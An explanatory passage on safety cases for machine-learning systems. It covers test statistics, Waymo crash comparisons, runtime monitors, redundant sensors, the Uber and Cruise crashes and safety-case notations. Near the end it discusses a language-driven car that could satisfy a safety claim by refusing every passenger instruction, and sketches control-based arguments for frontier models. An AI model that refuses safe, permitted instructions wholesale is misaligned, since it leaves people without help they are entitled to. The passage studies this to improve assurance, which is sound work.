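With a 1.5% doubt about the data, the uncertainty after 40,000 tests is 0.015, about the same as after 130 tests with perfect data. Even if all 130 succeeded, they would support only a failure rate of about 2.3% (3 ÷ 130), above the 2% that the target allows. Another 40,000 tests of the same kind would hardly help, so the developers would do better to check their labels and find out which images are missing.

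Someone still has to choose the trust figure, and counting half the uncertainty as success is a convention, but the method has the advantage of making these choices visible. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes an example in which a measured detection rate of 98% falls to a conservative 96% when analysts allow for the sample size, and to about 95% when they allow for how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy.

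### What driverless cars have shown on the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the most public data. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo publishes its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

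| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The largest reductions are in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15 for Waymo against 404 for the human benchmark) and single-vehicle injury crashes (2 against 72). Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of the benchmark's. Needless braking would cause crashes of this kind, but the counts do not show how often a Waymo car braked without reason or which car hit the other.

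The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they found 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared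 with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

Some outcomes, especially deaths, are still too rare to judge. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads, and Waymo has repeatedly changed its software over those miles.

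Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have had none about 15% of the time. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but that sample was also small.

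Other companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. This can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes than they do for human drivers, but not whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall.

### Disputes about the comparison

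Waymo chose the human benchmark, which affects the results a good deal. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own rates there are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the gap comes from the human benchmark rates, which are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The overall result is also fairly robust. Without any correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

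**The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars.** A careful driver in a new car may be much safer than the average. Waymo answers that researchers normally compare a new vehicle technology with the traffic it joins, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has tested whether older cars explain the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Impaired driving could explain more, but even if removing it halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower.

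Crash data on automated vehicles are poor. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that they are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS largely agrees. Its researchers had to decide case by case which crashes a person would have reported, and its president says the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Raw crash counts are even less useful because they don't account for miles driven. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

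Crash statistics miss some of the harm a driverless car can do, such as blocking a fire engine. Reed (2025), in *Why lower crash rates don’t always indicate safer roads*, calls for analysis that goes beyond them. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data leave out such vehicles too. It would omit, for example, a crash in which a Waymo car braked for no reason and the van behind swerved into a tree.

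The physician Jonathan Slotkin has compared Waymo's record to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) finds the comparison compelling but argues that far more miles are needed to support the trends. Waymo replies that statistical confidence depends on the number of events and the size of the difference, and does not require a fleet as large as the human-driven one.

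Waymo has driven enough miles to support a claim about injury crashes, but not yet about deaths or the safety of any one software version. An 82% reduction based on 183 injury crashes is far too large to be chance, and five billion miles would be necessary only if Waymo's cars were slightly better than human drivers. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check whether that decision was sound.

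## Limiting and watching the system in operation

No realistic amount of testing will show that SMIRK's detector makes a dangerous mistake only once in a million hours. Engineers can still build a safe car around a detector that fails more often, as long as other parts of the system limit the damage or detect the mistake in time. The safety claim then depends partly on those other parts, so engineers also need evidence that they work.

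### A simple check on a complex controller

In a common design, a complex controller runs the system while a much simpler one checks its commands and overrides any that break a safety rule. The complex controller can contain a lot of machine learning, but the checker must be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system, uses lane keeping as an example. A driver cannot correct a violent jerk of the steering, even with both hands on the wheel, so that hazard requires ASIL D, the highest automotive integrity level. A limiter on the steering force removes the hazard without having to detect the lane. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but most drivers can correct that, so one such failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable. About 3,000 hours of driving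 without one would confirm that rate.

The limiter works because a lane-keeping system never needs to steer violently, but SMIRK does need to brake at full power. A limiter that released the brakes after one second would help the driver of the van behind by capping the speed lost in a needless stop at about 25 km/h, but it would also prevent SMIRK from stopping for a real pedestrian, which takes 2.8 seconds from 70 km/h. A useful checker would have to detect whether somebody is in the road, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that computer vision offers no straightforward alternative to neural networks for such tasks.

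BMW's example design passes the output of its neural networks to simple, conventional code. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner) each have their own network for tracking objects. The code compares each measured distance with the minimum safe distance at the car's speed, and the car makes an emergency stop if the distance is too short in at least two of the three channels. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving. The emergency channels take over only if it reacts too weakly, so the safety argument does not depend on it. Engineers can test every line and branch of the voting code but cannot do the same for the three networks, so they still have to show how rarely two of them fail together.

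### Noticing when the detector is out of its depth

SMIRK could tell when it has left its permitted conditions by reading the vehicle's speed and headlight setting directly, detecting rain with a wiper sensor, and calculating the height of the sun from the time and the vehicle's position. It would need another detector to confirm that the road has no other traffic, and that detector would also make mistakes.

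Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose such checks for their self-parking car. The car measures light, fog, rain and speed as it drives. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related events, combines these readings with what the developers know about the detector and its training data to keep a running estimate of how likely the detector is to be right. They also refine the limits of the permitted conditions by learning rules from simulated drives. Someone should review those rules before a car uses them, because two of the published ones conflict. At 60 km/h in dry weather, one can put the car outside the limits while the other puts it inside.

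*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and detail with those of the training images.
- A model-failure monitor looked for unusual values inside the network itself.

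The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the network got about a fifth of them wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught, % of all images | Errors missed, % of all images | Correct results rejected, % of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
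| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model failure | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together cut the undetected errors by nearly half, but they rejected 41% of the images to do it. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the undetected errors to 12%, so a pilot relying on an accepted image would hardly be better off than without the monitors. The paper concludes that such monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

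The unfamiliar-input monitor appeared to do much better on images that the testers had deliberately spoiled, but with moderate blur it caught every error only because it rejected every image. With a different kind of blur, like a view through frosted glass, it caught just 16% of the errors at the middle setting.

These monitors perform poorly because an unfamiliar image is not necessarily a difficult one. A network may work well on a runway unlike any in its training data and fail on one that looks ordinary. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor on the actual mistakes of a person detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the same image from a large general-purpose vision model. It learned to make the two agree when the detector had found every person and disagree when the detector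 had missed someone.

On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. With three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images, the figure was only about 65%, hardly better than with no monitor.

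The improvement was much smaller in new conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from an average of 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new conditions, which its own results contradict. The monitor must also run a second large model on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

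Even a 5% false alarm rate is far too high for a monitor that runs continuously. At ten images a second, it would produce about 1,800 false alarms in an hour of perfect detection. Waiting for five alarms in a row would remove many of them, but at 70 km/h the car covers nearly 10 metres in that half-second. *RAPT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in humanoid robots, allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of episodes. At that setting, several existing detectors missed many anomalies, although they could distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall. An assessor should therefore ask how many failures a monitor catches at the false alarm rate the system can tolerate, rather than how well it performs on average.

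Designers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. When SMIRK's check rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake, which leaves the driver to deal with the danger. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK to work in the background with no driver interface, so the driver gets no warning when this happens.

### Three channels and the failures they share

Suppose a car has three channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and it brakes if at least two of them detect someone. It fails to brake when two or three channels miss the same pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the probability is:

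3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003, or 3 in a million

The vote also protects against needless braking, since one channel cannot trigger the brakes alone.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as heavy spray from a lorry. The other 95% are still independent:

- shared failures: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- independent failures of two or more channels: about 3 × 0.00095² = 2.7 in a million
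- total: about 53 in a million, or one pedestrian in 19,000

The car is now about 18 times as likely to miss a pedestrian, and shared failures make up 95% of the total. Halving the independent failures of every channel would lower the total only from 53 to 51 in a million, while halving the shared failures would lower it to about 28. Shared failures would contribute less to the total than independent ones only if they made up less than about 0.3% of each channel's failures.

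BMW's framework uses a similar calculation to reduce testing. In its example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. To allow for the small sample, the engineers add one to each number of failures and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 11 of every million encounters. Testing the whole car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support that estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

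Using independent channels reduces the number of tests by a larger factor when the target is stricter. Another of the framework's examples allows 5 failures in 10 million, which would take 2 million tests of the whole car. With three independent channels, about 2,450 tests without a failure in any channel would be enough, roughly 800 times fewer.

Both savings depend on the sensors failing independently, which the tests do not establish. If two sensors never both miss a pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, testers can say with 95% confidence only that they both miss one less than about 3 times in 1,000. That limit is about 270 times the rate in BMW's example, so the engineers need other reasons to believe that the failures are independent.

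Multiplying the channels' failure rates together also magnifies small mistakes in the inputs. At one point the paper rounds 1/1002 to 0.0001 instead of 0.001, and it makes the same tenfold error for the other two sensors. The combined failure rate then comes out a hundred times too low, so a design whose failure rate is 22 times the target of 5 in 10 million would appear to meet it.

BMW's engineers go beyond the simple calculation and describe several causes of failure that channels can share. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. The engineers use different types of sensor, train the channels on separate data and estimate failure rates separately for each hazardous scenario. They also use staged tests to look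 for influences on the failures, and include the important ones in a model of how the failures depend on one another.

The choice of tests affects which factors appear to matter. In an illustration with artificial data, 100 tests that changed one factor at a time failed to show that the angle of an obstructing vehicle matters. Another 96 tests that covered every combination of the factors did, because the angle had its largest effect at high speed.

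Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that separately trained networks doing the same vision task can make correlated errors even when their designs and training data differ. Giving the networks different views of an object reduced the correlation, but not by enough to allow the full reduction in the amount of test data needed. BMW's mixture of sensors is a stronger form of separation than different views, but an assessor should still ask for a measured rate of shared failures rather than accept an assumption that it is zero.

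### The human supervisor

Many safety cases, including SMIRK's, count a person as one of the safeguards, but people also fail, sometimes at a high rate.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with one operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres.

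Uber's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added that delay to prevent needless braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime.

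The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

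Tempe police calculated that the operator had looked down for nearly 7 of the last 22 minutes. If emergencies come at random moments, a supervisor who looks away 31% of the time will miss about three in ten of those that need an immediate response. Such a supervisor reduces crashes by a factor of about three at most. An analyst who assumed that the supervisor fails only once in 100 emergencies would underestimate the risk thirtyfold.

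Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had taken the second operator out of its test cars some months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the others.

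SMIRK's driver has to steer the whole time, so is more likely to be watching the road than Uber's operator was. A carmaker could use a camera to measure how often drivers are watching the road, and include the result in its safety case.

### Manoeuvres to a safe state

A car without an attentive driver has to protect its passengers and others by itself when something goes wrong. Under BMW's design, the car can slow down in heavy rain, prompt the driver to take over or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The problem that triggers one of these responses can also make it fail. For example, if the car loses control of its steering on ice, its brakes will also work badly.

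A fallback can also work as designed and still injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

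Analysts need to ask when each fallback would be unsafe, as they would for any other command. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact on a busy street but very dangerous if somebody is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

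Road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision, and Cruise's fleet had driven only about 5 million without a driver. A hazard analyst could have found the problem much sooner by asking what happens if the car misjudges where it was hit.

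### Keeping the safety case true after release

Some of the assumptions behind a safety case will turn out to be wrong, and others will stop being true. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the case, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea for UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. For SMIRK, the indicators might include:

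| Claim or assumption | What the carmaker measures | When it reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle is close behind for 5% of driving time | Time with a vehicle close behind | Above 10%, where the rating for needless braking rises from ASIL C to ASIL D |
| SMIRK rarely brakes without cause | Needless stops per million hours | Significantly above the rate in the safety case |
| The check for unfamiliar images accepts pedestrians whatever they wear | Rejected pedestrians, by type of clothing | Any group above the 7% limit on missed pedestrians |
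| Drivers keep watching the road | Share of time drivers look away | Above the share assumed in the risk assessment |

The carmaker can act on any of these indicators before anyone is hurt, but it has to collect the data. If SMIRK rejects an image of a road worker, it will not report a missed pedestrian, so somebody would have to review a sample of the rejected images.

A Waymo recall shows why crash counts are not enough. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases since the start of the school year. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, so its injury record did not reveal the problem. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the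 district reported further violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation. Operators therefore also need an indicator that shows whether an update has fixed the problem.

Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as setting a monitor. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass no more than one stopped school bus in 1,000, and its fleet encounters 2,000 of them a month. Two violations a month would be consistent with the claim. The table shows how often each of two thresholds would reopen the case:

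| True rate of violations | Reopen at 4 a month | Reopen at 6 a month |
|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 14% of months | 2% of months |
| Twice the claimed rate | 57% | 21% |
| Five times the claimed rate | 99% | 93% |

Either threshold would quickly expose a serious problem, but the higher one would usually miss a doubling in any single month. To detect smaller changes, the company could combine data from several months. It could also look for clusters of incidents. BMW's framework describes a team that reviews, around the clock, every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet and can shut the system down on particular stretches of road if unexpected incidents accumulate there.

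**Dynamic safety cases.** Engineers who update a model every few weeks cannot rewrite a long safety document by hand for each update. In a dynamic safety case, software links the claims to current evidence and flags any claim that has lost its support. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes recording each piece of evidence in a form that software can read, with the property, the measure, the result, the test conditions and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the exact file that the developers tested. Retraining the model changes the code, so old test results can't be applied to the new version unnoticed. An automatic gate then blocks any release that breaks a stated limit.

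Such a gate would have caught SMIRK's problem with repeated misses if it had used the 1% limit in the requirements rather than the 3% that the testers applied. The rules for combining evidence need as much scrutiny as the limits. Zhao suggests that a conservative score for two models that vote together could be the lower of their individual scores, so models that score 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.6. But if the vote is right only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4.

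**Updates from an outside supplier.** Many companies build products on a language model that another company runs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product owner cannot control whether the supplier changes the model, so the owner cannot freeze the version it assessed. Zhao's hash would not help, because the owner never has the model's file.

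The owner can ask for a contract that fixes the version and guarantees notice of changes. It can also run the same test cases regularly and compare each answer with the previous one, because the error rate can stay the same while the errors change. If the old and new models each get 30 of 3,000 cases wrong, both have an error rate of 1%, but 20 of the new model's errors may be new and affect patients whom the old model served well. Until somebody has examined the new errors, the owner should keep using the old version or, if the supplier has withdrawn it, switch to a fallback that does not depend on the model.

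## Building the safety argument

SMIRK's carmaker now has hazard tables, error counts, test reports and a plan for monitoring its cars, but it still has to explain why this material shows that SMIRK is safe enough. Engineers usually draw this explanation as a diagram, so that a reviewer can question one step at a time.

### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) arranges an argument as a tree, with the main claim as the top goal. The author divides this goal into smaller ones, explains the division in a "strategy", and continues until each goal is narrow enough to support with a "solution", which is a reference to evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications.

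Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three basic parts. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that links evidence or smaller claims to the larger claim they support.

Borg and colleagues used GSN for SMIRK, but their argument covers only the learned component. A small argument for the whole system might look like this:

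| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | SMIRK is acceptably safe as a driver assistance system in its permitted conditions |
| Context | The table of permitted conditions; a definition of "acceptably safe" (missing) |
| Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard that the analysts identified |
| Goal 1 | SMIRK rarely fails to brake for a pedestrian |
| Evidence for goal 1 | It missed 3.2% of pedestrians in images within 50 metres, and began braking for all 25 pedestrians in the main system tests |
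| Goal 2 | SMIRK rarely brakes without cause |
| Evidence for goal 2 | It produced false positives in 0.015% of images, and did not brake for any of the simple shapes |
| Assumptions | The driver watches the road; the list of hazards is complete; the simulator behaves like a real road |

The definition is missing because the published case sets no tolerable number of collisions. The wording of goal 1 also matters. The car still hit two of those 25 pedestrians, so the same tests would be weak evidence for the claim that "SMIRK rarely hits a pedestrian".

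GSN lets an author attach the 3.2% directly to goal 1. In CAE, the author must write down the rule connecting them, such as "if SMIRK misses few pedestrians in single images, it will brake in time for nearly all of them". A reviewer can easily challenge that rule, since SMIRK's misses come in runs and mostly involve the road worker. A GSN author can record the same rule as a justification, but may not think to. However, GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which a basic CAE diagram leaves to the wording of the claims.

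### Dividing the claim for a whole system

The York researchers who developed AMLAS for learned components also developed a companion method, SACE, for the system that contains those components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this into the claims that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it.

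SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, and look for new failures that the design itself could introduce. In the seventh stage, they must show that the system recognises the boundary of its operating context, crosses it safely, and has a way to keep risk low outside it. The eighth stage is verification.

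Authors also have to write confidence arguments, which are separate arguments about how much confidence the main argument deserves. For example, a claim that all hazards are under control is weak if the list of hazards is poor, so they explain how the analysts produced and checked the list. They also have to justify the description of the operating context. An office robot's developers might list "walls" and "doors" but forget that a laser scanner may not detect translucent ones.

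SACE leaves two large gaps. Its top claim covers the system's whole life, but its activities stop when the system goes into use. It also assumes someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second gap by placing an ethical argument above SACE. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the argument weighs safety against other values, links social claims to technical ones, and builds on established safety practice. The top claim is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risk and the tolerable limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. One supporting claim is that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit. The system argument, based on SACE, sits below the ethical argument, as do arguments about individual models, which are based on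 AMLAS if a model has one specific purpose.

In the case of a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a reviewer can trace the safety argument from a clinical hazard to a term in the training formula. The hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, which can harm the patient. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. Its developers retrained it with information about the relative change in dose and a penalty for large changes, which cut the figure to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' figure, and an assessor would also want to know whether the retrained model treats sepsis as well as before.

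The ethical claims are harder to support in this way. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

In UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall level of risk set in the safety case. The developer therefore has to state and defend that level. The standard also has a clause on hazards that arise when a vehicle is not on a mission, such as during charging, towing or maintenance.

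Waymo's method has a place for such hazards too. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, start from the claim that Waymo's driverless taxi service carries no unreasonable risk. They divide the risk by its source:

- **Architectural hazards** come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- **Behavioural hazards** come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
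- **In-service operational hazards** come from everything around the driving, such as a stranger getting into the car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo sorts its acceptance criteria along five dimensions: the possible severity of the harm; whether the car started the conflict or responded to someone else's; whether the criterion concerns traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions; whether the car is fully working or degraded; and whether the criterion can judge a single event or only totals. Engineers can map their criteria onto these dimensions to find areas that no criterion covers. For example, a company that relied only on collision rates would find that it had no criteria for traffic law.

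However, including an area in the scheme does not guarantee good evidence for it. Waymo published these dimensions more than two years before it recalled its cars for illegally driving past stopped school buses. The 2023 paper also describes Waymo's method without presenting its safety case, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence covers each area.

Waymo writes the claims in its safety case as plain-language tables and assesses the credibility of the argument separately from that of the evidence. Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues describe the decision to release a system as an assessment of the residual risk of each new deployment. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria for that decision and says the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case.

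The methods overlap, but each makes its author state something that the others leave out or treat more lightly:

| Method | What the author must state | What this would mean for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | What happens outside the permitted conditions | SMIRK would have to recognise dusk and hand over safely, but it has no display to warn the driver |
| BIG | Who benefits and who bears the risk | Pedestrians gain protection, while people in following vehicles take on a new risk |
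| UL 4600 | The overall risk to achieve, and the hazards when the vehicle is not on a mission | The carmaker would need a collision limit, and a check that a repair has not left the camera misaligned |
| Waymo's method | Who started the conflict, and whether a criterion can judge a single event | SMIRK starts the conflict when it brakes for a cone, and all its error targets are percentages |

A carmaker could use SACE for the structure of its safety argument, add the fairness claims from BIG, and check its acceptance criteria against Waymo's dimensions.

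### When a passenger can give instructions

SMIRK performs a single function and accepts no instructions. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written or spoken language as input and produces driving actions. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or turn, so the passenger's instructions become a source of hazards.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) develop an argument for SimLingo, a VLA-based research system that drives in a simulator. They list five functions, including interpreting the camera image and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each hazardous combination of function and situation, they consider what would happen if the function failed and rate the risk. They use this analysis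 to build a reusable piece of argument, called "reject instruction", that the car refuses dangerous orders in each situation.

A car that refused every instruction would satisfy that claim. Yu and colleagues therefore extend the hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction, and add a second pattern called "accept adequate instructions". The same instruction can fall under either pattern depending on the situation. For example, "reverse" is safe in an empty driveway but could kill a child behind the car.

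They do not rate the risk of the safe events, on the grounds that these involve no hazard. They say SimLingo should accept safe instructions because it must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, refusing a safe instruction can itself be dangerous. If a passenger shouts "stop" because they have seen a child whom the camera has missed, the car should stop. Wrongly refusing an instruction therefore needs a risk rating as well.

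The "reject instruction" claim is also not fully independent of the system's ability to abandon a manoeuvre. Suppose a passenger says "overtake that lorry" while a car is approaching in the other lane. SimLingo has to detect the approaching car both to refuse the instruction and to abandon the manoeuvre later. Its only sensor is a camera, so one missed detection could defeat both protections, and an assessor should not count them as independent. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately malicious instructions to future work, although these are probably the hardest cases.

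### Claims about capability and claims about a baseline

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence that people use in safety cases for AI. Their categories overlap on purpose. The table applies four of their claim types to an invented driving assistant:

| Type of claim | Example | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | It is safe on motorways in dry weather | The estimated risk there is below a set limit | Tests and a risk model |
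| Control-based | It cannot operate the brakes | The design gives it no connection to them | Inspection or formal proof |
| Intrinsic | It will not agree to overtake into oncoming traffic | Training has made it refuse | Adversarial tests and study of the model's internals |
| Marginal | It is at least as safe as the system it replaces | It does no worse under the same conditions | A controlled comparison |

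Control-based and intrinsic claims are tested differently. Engineers can examine a separate filter that blocks dangerous orders, but if the refusal comes from the model's training, they have to rely mainly on observing how the model behaves.

A marginal claim is useful when nobody knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a government office where two people used to score each supplier's bid. The office replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. No bid has a definitively correct score, so the safety case compares how consistent the old and new pairs of reviewers are. Two people were inconsistent in 3.0% of reviews, while a person and the model were inconsistent in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is at least as consistent as the old one.

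That conclusion needs more support. If each figure came from 1,000 reviews, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1.7 percentage points better to 1.3 points worse. The case also sets an acceptance threshold of 5%. If this refers to the difference between the two processes, the new one could pass with inconsistencies in 8% of reviews, compared with 3% for the old one, which would contradict the claim that it is "no worse".

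Consistency can also rise because the remaining reviewer sees the model's assessment and reasons and simply follows the model. Two reviewers who make the same mistake are still consistent, so a comparison of this kind in a hospital would need an outcome that the model cannot influence, such as a later biopsy result.

The baseline may be unsafe. In their review, Lee and colleagues found that authors often claim their system does no worse than a baseline without saying whether anyone assured the baseline. They also found that at most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release.

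### The dispute over frontier models

A general-purpose model without a stated use has no operating context to put in the diagram. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have therefore based their safety cases mainly on what a model can do.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2024, which Habli and colleagues redraw in GSN. The top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that something reduces the risk, such as outside controls, the model's own trustworthy behaviour or oversight by a credible AI adviser.

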